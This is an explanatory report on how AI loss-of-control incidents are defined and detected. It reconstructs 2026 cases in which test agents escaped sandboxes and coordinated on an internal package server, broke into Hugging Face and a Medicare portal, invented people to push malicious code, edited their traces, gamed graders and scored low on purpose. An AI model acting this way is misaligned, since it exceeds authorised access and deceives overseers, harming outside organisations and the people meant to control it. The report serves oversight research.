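# Detecting loss-of-control incidents in advanced AI: what developers, compute providers and safety institutes each do

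## What counts as a loss-of-control incident, and who is placed to see one

A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside the limits its operators have authorised and nobody corrects it in time, whether or not harm follows. Loss of control itself is more serious, because people can no longer adequately constrain, correct or stop the system. For years researchers discussed it mostly through imagined scenarios. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) records that in the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their systems had acted on outside websites and networks without permission. After these disclosures, it mattered in practice who had noticed each case and how late.

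Most of these cases involve agents, which are AI models connected to tools and able to take many steps on their own. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each answer, an agent may work for hours, opening web pages, filling in forms, running programs and using the results to choose its next step, while a person checks on it occasionally or not at all. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting other systems. People sometimes misconfigure the isolation, and testers deliberately relax it for tests that need a live internet connection.

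People who run agents watch them with monitors and telemetry. A monitor is software, often an AI model itself, that reads an agent's actions or its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers) and flags what looks wrong. Monitors miss some problems and also raise false alarms. If a monitor's false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) is high, staff soon stop reading its alerts. Telemetry is cruder and consists of automatic records of what a system does, such as network traffic, power use and log-ins. An engineer can learn from telemetry that a machine sent a lot of data to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning, but she needs other evidence to work out why.

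### One event, several counts

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) defined loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Later papers often quote this definition. It has the advantage that nobody has to establish the AI's motives to apply it. "Potentially catastrophic" is harder to apply, because almost any failure qualifies if one imagines enough further steps, but very few do if one considers only what actually happened.

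Another complaint is that such definitions never explain what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control comes in degrees and is always relative to who holds it and at what level. This relativity matters for detection because a customer may be unable to stop an agent that the company hosting it can switch off immediately. But the definition would not work as the basis for an alarm. Chin and colleagues hold that the potential for loss of control, in their sense, has existed for a long time, so the alarm would be on constantly.

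Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to settle the matter by looking at what people mean when they write about loss of control concretely. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for anyone to put a price on the outcome. The team placed those 12 on two axes, severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and drew three degrees from the result:

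- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper boundary is a loss of about $1.4 billion, which is the $1 billion at which a US government risk assessment of 2011 began to treat a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still do it at a cost.
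- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as anything can be. Human extinction is the main example.

Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded loss of control, four were strict, and none was a deviation. The least costly scenario came to about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that deviation is not loss of control. They classify two real cases as deviations: a coding agent wiped a company's database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and a shopping agent bought an item when its user had only asked for the cheapest option.

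The inference is less well supported than the taxonomy. People who write scenarios write about disasters, so small events may be missing from their work only because they make dull scenarios. Stix and colleagues also used a single economic estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph has no place for an event that causes almost no economic loss but is very hard to stop. An agent running unobtrusively on somebody else's machine would be such an event, and it is the kind that anyone monitoring for incidents would most want to know about. The team does acknowledge that some contained deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

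An invented case shows how much the choice of definition matters. A haulage firm sets an agent to tidy its delivery records overnight and allows it to use one server. At one in the morning, the agent starts a second server on the firm's account to speed up the work. It tidies the records correctly. At nine, a clerk sees a $60 charge, asks around, and switches off the extra server.

By the plain test of limits and timely correction, this is a loss-of-control incident, because the agent went beyond what the firm had authorised and nobody corrected it for eight hours. On Apollo's scale it is a deviation, which does not count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, reserves the term for severe scenarios where regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible", which excludes this case because the clerk needed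 only one click. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct a model. Read literally, that covers this case, though Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters had anything so small in mind. RAND's wording could be read either way.

Incident databases mostly use harm as their test instead. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares them and notes that the AI Incident Database collects alleged events of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The unauthorised server's $60 charge hardly qualifies, but the incident would belong in the database if the agent had also corrupted the delivery records.

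Whether an event counts can also depend on who instructed the agent. In October 2026 three US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued voluntary guidance on handling what they call an "SI (super intelligence) control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator imposed. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. "Uninstructed" excludes actions prompted by an outsider. If a stranger had planted the idea of a second server in one of the delivery records, the event would therefore fall outside the agencies' definition, even though the firm would still have had a stray server it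 didn't know about for eight hours.

Depending on how "incident" is defined, the same thousand events could count as a thousand incidents or none. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) credit the Loss of Control Observatory with documenting hundreds of real-world incidents. They also say that they could not validate their own methods against real-world incidents because nobody had confirmed any. These statements can both be true if the first uses "incident" in a weaker sense than the second. In August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) relayed the Observatory's latest figure of more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double the number in June. That figure counts reports, including reports of systems that lied or ignored instructions. It might have risen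 because agents misbehaved more, because more people were using them, or because more people thought to report what they saw.

The disagreement over the term continues in the 2026 cases. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, citing agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). Under the Safety Report's definition, that takeover would not qualify if OpenAI could regain control of its machines at a tolerable cost.

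The broad definition is better for detection. Someone watching an agent cannot know how long a problem will persist or how much harm it will do, and the first minutes of a bounded loss of control may look just like the haulage firm's stray server. The narrow definitions are useful for deciding how urgently to raise the alarm, either as the facts come in or afterwards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own work, warns that conflating the degrees of loss of control invites overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones. That is a fair reason to label incidents carefully, but not to leave small ones unrecorded.

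### Detection, prevention and response

Safety engineers have long treated control as a loop of sensing a system's state, deciding what to do about it, and acting. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one such method to AI. In this method, a system is safe while it stays inside set bounds, and when it leaves them, some part of the loop has failed. Detection is the sensing part. Prevention comes earlier and keeps the agent inside those bounds, through measures such as narrow permissions or a well-built sandbox. Response comes afterwards, when people stop the agent, cancel its passwords and rebuild the machines it touched.

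In the haulage case, a rule that blocked new servers on the firm's account would have been prevention, and an alert at one minute past one would have been detection. The response was flawless but began only after eight hours. That delay was the detection lag, the time between the start of unauthorised activity and its recognition by someone able to act. How long a lag is tolerable depends on the job. Eight hours matters little for delivery records but might be ruinous for an agent that moves money. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military systems, proposes that control has failed once people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action within the time the mission requires.

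Poor detection also makes it harder to respond well, because an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may switch off far more than it needs to. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, advises organisations to assume that incidents are inevitable and to strengthen the controls that detect them as well as those that prevent them. The institute argues that ordinary methods for handling computer incidents fall short because nobody can observe why an AI system made a decision. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but their ability to notice a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

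### Able to, inclined to, did

The Safety Report distinguishes an AI system's capability to undermine human control from its propensity, meaning its tendency to use that capability against people's intentions. Capability is not evidence of propensity, and neither shows whether an incident is happening. The report also considers the deployment environment, which includes how critical the systems the AI works with are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud servers may run on the same model and pose quite different risks.

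Capability, propensity and actual events each require different evidence. Evaluators measure capability by giving a model tasks, often while strongly encouraging it to succeed. They measure propensity by running the model many times in situations where it could misbehave but has not been told to, and counting how often it does. Evidence of an event appears in logs, invoices and complaints. Confusing the three leads to false reports of incidents and to missed warnings. In one laboratory study that the Safety Report describes, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when it had the chance. This showed a worrying ability but was not an incident, because the researchers had arranged the whole situation. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly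 copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so no email was copied. The scripts showed ability and some sign of a tendency, but a monitor that looked only for stolen email would have detected nothing.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence on ability and tendency. It finds emerging support for strategic deception and for reward hacking, in which a model scores well through a shortcut its designers did not intend. The evidence on situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, remains highly contested. Its low ratings reflect immature tests, according to the review, and should not reassure anyone about the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges current capabilities insufficient for loss of control, which it defines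 strictly as having no clear path back, but notes that today's systems already use their limited abilities in certain scenarios.

Tests are also limited because some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. The Safety Report cites experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would bring restrictions. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and somebody still has to monitor the system while it is in use.

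### Who sees what

Three kinds of organisation are well placed to help watch for loss-of-control incidents. The developer trains the model and usually runs it. A compute provider rents out the data-centre hardware on which models are trained and run. A safety institute is a national public body that tests advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart at NIST, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

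| Party | Sees directly | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model behaviour, chain of thought, test scores, internal logs | What happens on a customer's own systems, and what limits the customer set |
| Compute provider | Accounts and payments, hardware use, network traffic | What a job is for, and whether anyone authorised it |
| Safety institute | Results of its own tests, and what developers and others report | Systems in everyday use, unless somebody grants access |

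Some developers own their data centres, so one company has both the developer's view and the compute provider's. When a model runs entirely on its user's own machine, both views may be lost. Somani and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about openly released models, which anyone can modify with little oversight.

In the haulage firm's case, the developer, if it looked, would find an agent starting a server, which agents do all day with their users' permission. The compute provider would see a known customer buying a little more of what it always buys. The safety institute would know nothing unless someone reported the incident. Only the firm knew that the agent had permission for just one server, and its staff were asleep. Whether an act is unauthorised depends on somebody's instructions, which the party with the best telemetry may never have seen.

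Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners in security, open-source investigation and AI safety, describe the same mismatch on a larger scale. Many of the most revealing traces, such as model telemetry and internal logs, are closed to outsiders. Cloud companies can see the traffic between agents and the most capable models, but they are not the ones currently looking for AI safety problems. Most safety work is done in laboratory conditions before release, so it does not cover what happens once a model is running inside an institution alongside older software it was never tested with. Their example is a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025 the agent was given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, and caused a 13-hour outage. They propose that safety institutes act as intermediaries for access to the closed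 data. The Safety Report likewise lists fragmented information sharing between developers, the organisations that deploy AI and infrastructure providers among the main difficulties for policymakers.

In July 2025, a RAND report by Somani and colleagues described the position from which later work started. Governments and others had no common framework for analysing loss of control. There was no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to it, how safeguards might interact with those capabilities, or which warning signs were best to watch. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers monitoring their own systems, with little checking by independent third parties. No one had set a clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report's first recommendation was that governments agree with developers on a shared definition and detection criteria.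 Apollo's three degrees followed in November 2025, and in February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposed graded warning levels. The US agencies defined a control incident and a near-miss in October 2026, almost fifteen months after RAND's report, but no company has to use their definitions.

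## How the incidents of 2026 were noticed, and by whom

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. The delay is longer if measured from May, when people at the company saw closely related behaviour. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives enough dates to reconstruct what staff saw and how they interpreted it.

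### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents ran in sandboxes on OpenAI's research network. Many of them were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared internal package server. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to break into the package server to get the files, failed, and left behind a file of its own. Four days later another agent, also missing something it needed, left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and wrote their own, using the server as a message board without OpenAI's authorisation.

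By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report does not say which team this was or whom the team told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which one machine tries many entry points on others to see which are open. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They saw that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way to move through the network, yet the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. By then the agents had held administrator access to the server for most of a day. The report gives no reason for the advice, but the staff may have thought the activity was acceptable because a hacking test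 is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking.

The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the server, and the outage triggered an alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken over the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and told the vendor. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication with each other. Their own responders had described the board eight days before the outage alert, and another team had seen it in May. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC unless marked otherwise), agents were back on the internet.

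The break-in at Hugging Face followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned board from 7 to 13 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July. Hugging Face's count seems to include preparatory steps on other companies' machines, since the activity inside its own systems lasted only about two and a half days.

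Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, and that a correlation between several signals exposed the compromise "earlier this week". The detection therefore came between Monday 13 July and the day of publication, two to five days after the agents got in. The intrusion was hard to detect because most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), and the agent issued its destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates the result. An alarm triggered only by damage would have had little to detect. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some delay.

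Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had the traces of the attack, and OpenAI had what its responders had found on 27 June and 5 July, but neither company saw the connection when they discussed the incident. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its evidence. It is not clear when anyone at Hugging Face first noticed the name.

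OpenAI finally learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face by following up an alert about a separate attack by agents on its own infrastructure. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged odd activity by accounts belonging to the package server. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the test runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stashed and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

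By OpenAI's account, no alert at OpenAI revealed that its agents were inside another company's systems. If the agents had gone quiet after 13 July, this might not have been discovered until someone at Hugging Face recognised a server name.

The compromise of Hugging Face came 9 days before 20 July (11 by Hugging Face's own dates), the outage alert 15 days before, the port-sweep alert 23, the internal team's observation of 26 May 55, and the first failed attempt on the package server 73. Which of these counts as the detection lag depends on what the internal team understood and whether it could have stopped a training run. If it could, OpenAI detected the problem almost at once and then responded extremely slowly. The 55-day figure is more useful than a verdict on detection, because it measures how long the organisation held the relevant information without understanding it. OpenAI concedes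 that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### The UK institute's tests

A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. It ran 122 tests with seven models to compare two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking ability. The tests deliberately allowed internet access and ran without the developers' misuse filters, so this was not a sandbox escape. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same test. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it.

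On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and ended every run within an hour, but the alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action.

Luck also helped, because general security monitoring caught an unusual traffic route when nothing in place was designed to detect an agent inventing people. AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

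People outside AISI had also noticed suspicious activity. The maintainer refused the code, and when somebody challenged the contribution in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. To them, the agent looked like one of the suspicious contributors that open-source projects often get, and they had no way to know it was part of a government test.

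A monitor that compared the agents' actions with their instructions might have done no better. AISI intended the agents to stay off the open internet and leave real people alone, but had not put this in their instructions because until then it had not been clear that anyone needed to.

### Cases that turned up in old records

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that reviewers found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had got into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six hit the same target, which makes three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding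 with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Anthropic was using.

The reviewers had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest cases date from April, but Anthropic does not give the day, so the longest lag was between 85 and 114 days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry of Python software. The registry automatically removed it after about an hour, without anyone learning that an AI model had misbehaved, but the package had already run on 15 real systems.

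Anthropic already had the warning signs in its transcripts. In all four runs against the first target, Opus 4.7's written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model continued. Early in Mythos 5's run, its reasoning included the statement that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the internet was fake. A person reading any of these transcripts would have stopped the test. But the six runs were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and a monitor that wrongly flagged just one harmless run in a thousand would have added roughly 140 false alarms. That number is manageable in a review lasting a few days, but would be more tiresome to check every day.

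In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The article doesn't give the dates needed to calculate a lag.

OpenAI found an incident in Australia by reviewing billions of past agent runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Between 4 and 5 am AEST on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. Services Australia, which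 runs the portal, received an email from OpenAI on 10 September. Staff there read it the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in.

OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government classed the impact as low. Detection was still poor. According to the published timeline, nobody at either organisation noticed the intrusion while it was happening, and the portal's owner learned of it only because OpenAI wrote to them.

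California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the complaint describes a training run on 20 September in which an agent got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, OpenAI had cut its detection time from weeks to minutes, and most of the remaining delay was between detection and human intervention.

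### The cases side by side

| Case | Start | First signal | Recognition | Who noticed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents getting out of the research network | 8 May (failed attempt); 26 May (success) | About 26 May: a team sees forbidden internet access | In part on 5 July; in full on 20 July | An internal team, then security and outage monitoring | 55 days from first signal |
| Hugging Face break-in, as seen from OpenAI | 11 July (9 July by Hugging Face's dates) | 19 July: alert about a separate attack | 20 July | OpenAI's responders, with Hugging Face's help | 9 days (or 11) |
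| The same break-in, as seen from Hugging Face | As above | Combined telemetry signals; day unknown | Between 13 and 16 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | 2 to 5 days (or 4 to 7) |
| AISI's hacking tests | 25 July | 28 July: unusual outgoing data | 28 July | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic's three cases | April for the earliest; day unknown | The models' written reasoning, unread at the time | 24 July | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
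| Meta's tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | None known before the review | By 12 August at OpenAI; 11 to 15 September at Services Australia | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | Up to 54 days at OpenAI; 84 to 88 at Services Australia |
| OpenAI training run (alleged) | 20 September | Within minutes | About two hours later | OpenAI; human reviewers ended the run | About two hours |

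Most of the incidents in the table seem to have left signals, but developers missed or misjudged them, and those two failures call for different remedies. At Anthropic, the evidence was in transcripts that nobody was reading, and OpenAI likewise discovered the Medicare break-in when it reviewed its records. A cheap automated reader might have found these incidents much sooner. At OpenAI in June, people read the signal, traced it to its source, described it accurately and let the run continue. More alerts would not obviously have helped them, because it had not occurred to them that agents leaving notes for one another on a package server could be an emergency. AISI's staff recognized that possibility by 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and shut everything down within the hour.

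Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in the table known to have detected the intruder itself. It had the kind of staff and software that a statistics portal lacks.

One company's public disclosure was the most useful warning the next one received. Hugging Face published on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July then prompted Anthropic to go back through its transcripts. Relying on these warnings is awkward because each company decides for itself how much to disclose.

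That discretion also limits what the table can show. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported a further batch on 16 September. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by November but had told investigators that there had been more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, but if it is correct, the public has heard of at most about a third of the incidents. Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports the company's findings that the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, and that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root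 cause. The 70 days include time that companies spent investigating and repairing, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly they noticed the incidents.

A more basic problem with averaging lags is that an incident is counted only once somebody discovers it. One that began in May and is still undiscovered has a longer lag than any in the table, but it isn't included in the average. The true lags are therefore probably longer than the known ones, though nobody can estimate how much longer from the disclosures alone.

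### What the cases are evidence of

People who agree on these dates disagree about what went wrong. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two camps. AI safety researchers have largely attributed the incidents to a failure of alignment, meaning that training produced models that do not behave as their developers intend. They expect worse incidents as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly. Cybersecurity practitioners have largely attributed the incidents to companies skipping basic precautions.

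Much of the evidence for the alignment reading comes from OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and found that agents probed their surroundings out of bounds more often as the run went on. Some had earned reward for it. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and received full credit. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

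Instructions to hack don't explain all of these incidents. KQED noted that the models had no instructions to break into another company's servers. A stronger reason is that two agents attacked servers during tasks unrelated to hacking. The agent of 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the agent in the Medicare case was looking up health spending.

If this reading is right, monitoring should start long before the model reaches anyone's network. The useful measurements are how often the model tries to use tools it was not given, what it does when a task cannot be done, and whether either behaviour changes during training. Incidents also have to be graded by severity, because a stable total can hide a rise in serious cases. OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, while the serious kind, such as sharing data they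 were not meant to share, rose sharply.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, strongly supports the security reading. He called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, and his complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the earlier signs. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic takes a version of the security view of its own cases. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models believed what they had been told about the internet. That explanation fits the runs in which the models never doubted they were in a simulation, but not the four in which Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and kept going. Anthropic itself says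 that Mythos 5 fell short of how it should behave.

On the security view, the signs to watch for are the same as for a human intruder: new administrator accounts, credentials in unexpected places and traffic to unfamiliar addresses. The table gives this view some support. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 28 July and Hugging Face's discovery all came from ordinary security or reliability monitoring, and nobody needed a theory of machine motivation to notice an unauthorized user on a server.

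Kapoor and Narayanan stand between the two camps, but closer to the security one. They hold that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they also consider controlling more capable agents an unsolved research problem, so more disciplined use of thirty-year-old security practices will not be enough. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat. Unlike many safety researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan expect an extra dollar to do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards that make companies adopt the tools they already have. If they are right, monitoring should cover the company as well as the agent, including whether alerts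 reach someone who is both allowed and willing to stop a run. The events of 27 June support this better than any argument in the technical literature.

Their view fits the 2026 cases best, at least on detection. The agents left plenty of evidence, and much of the delay came from people who did not look at it or act on it. The alignment reading may be the better guide to later cases, because if it is right, the evidence will deteriorate.

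Kapoor and Narayanan are more confident than the sample allows when they take comfort from rogue agents having come to public attention while still "incompetent at hiding their traces". An agent that hid its traces well would not have come to public attention. Some agents have already made clumsy attempts. AISI's agent edited its own history when challenged, and OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs to deceive the automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read. The retrospective reviews by OpenAI and Anthropic are the best available check on whether quieter agents went unnoticed, but they can reveal only what the logs recorded.

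## Capability thresholds: how developers judge that a model could escape control

Besides logging what an agent has done, developers test what a model could do if it tried to evade them. Several have published capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they will add safeguards or stop. A working threshold would help with detection even if no company ever paused a model because of it, because staff who know that a model can break into servers have more reason to treat a strange note on a package server as an emergency.

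### From a scenario to a trigger

To set a capability threshold, developers pick a threat scenario and list the abilities a model would need to bring it about. They then write a test for each ability, choose the score that would worry them, leave a safety margin below it, and decide what they will do when a model gets there. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal set of abilities a model must have to cause a given harm, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

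A model could escape control by self-replicating, which means copying itself to machines its developer does not control and continuing to run there, so that nobody can simply switch it off. It must get its own weights, pay for computers or get access to them another way, install a working copy, and keep that copy running when people try to remove it. A model that fails at any one step cannot self-replicate, so an evaluator learns most from the step the model is least able to do.

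The UK's AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Agents attempt its 65 tasks in controlled environments. The tasks cover obtaining weights, computing power and money, and keeping a copy running. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI still thought a real attempt to spread across the internet was unlikely to succeed. It had simplified many of the tasks, and it had not seen a model try to replicate unprompted.

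An average across tasks can also understate the change, because a risk that depends on several steps can stay negligible for years and then grow very quickly. Suppose replication took four independent steps. A model with a 5% chance at each step would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts. At 60% per step, it would succeed about once in eight. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate AISI's results, since real steps are not independent and an agent can retry a failed one.

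A model that fails every attempt at a test may still be able to pass it. If it fails 20 times out of 20, the upper limit on its true success rate is about 14% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time (0.861^20 ≈ 0.05). An evaluator would need 299 failures in a row to bring that limit below 1%. Even 1% may be too high for a company that runs many agents. If each of the 1,200 or so agents on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board had tried something that works 1% of the time, about 12 would have succeeded.

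Test results also go out of date. If ability doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold between six-monthly tests. A developer whose best model scored half the threshold in January could have a model well over it by July without having run another test. Until October 2024, Anthropic tested every three months, during which ability would grow about 1.7-fold at the same rate. It moved to six months because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing.

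Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report may describe its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. By the end of a six-month cycle, readers could be relying on evidence seven months old, which is enough time for about 3.4-fold growth. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. This requirement removes much of the delay, provided Anthropic makes that determination promptly.

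A safety margin is supposed to absorb this growth. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It replaced the number with informal estimates because it did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure. As a result, outsiders can no longer check whether the margin is large enough.

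### What the three companies have promised

Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Fewer dealt with an AI system acting against its operators. Naver and xAI listed loss of control by name, DeepMind listed misalignment, and Magic listed autonomous replication. Meta's policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It set its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out an attack, whereas nobody had asked the agents of summer 2026 to attack the outside organisations they broke into.

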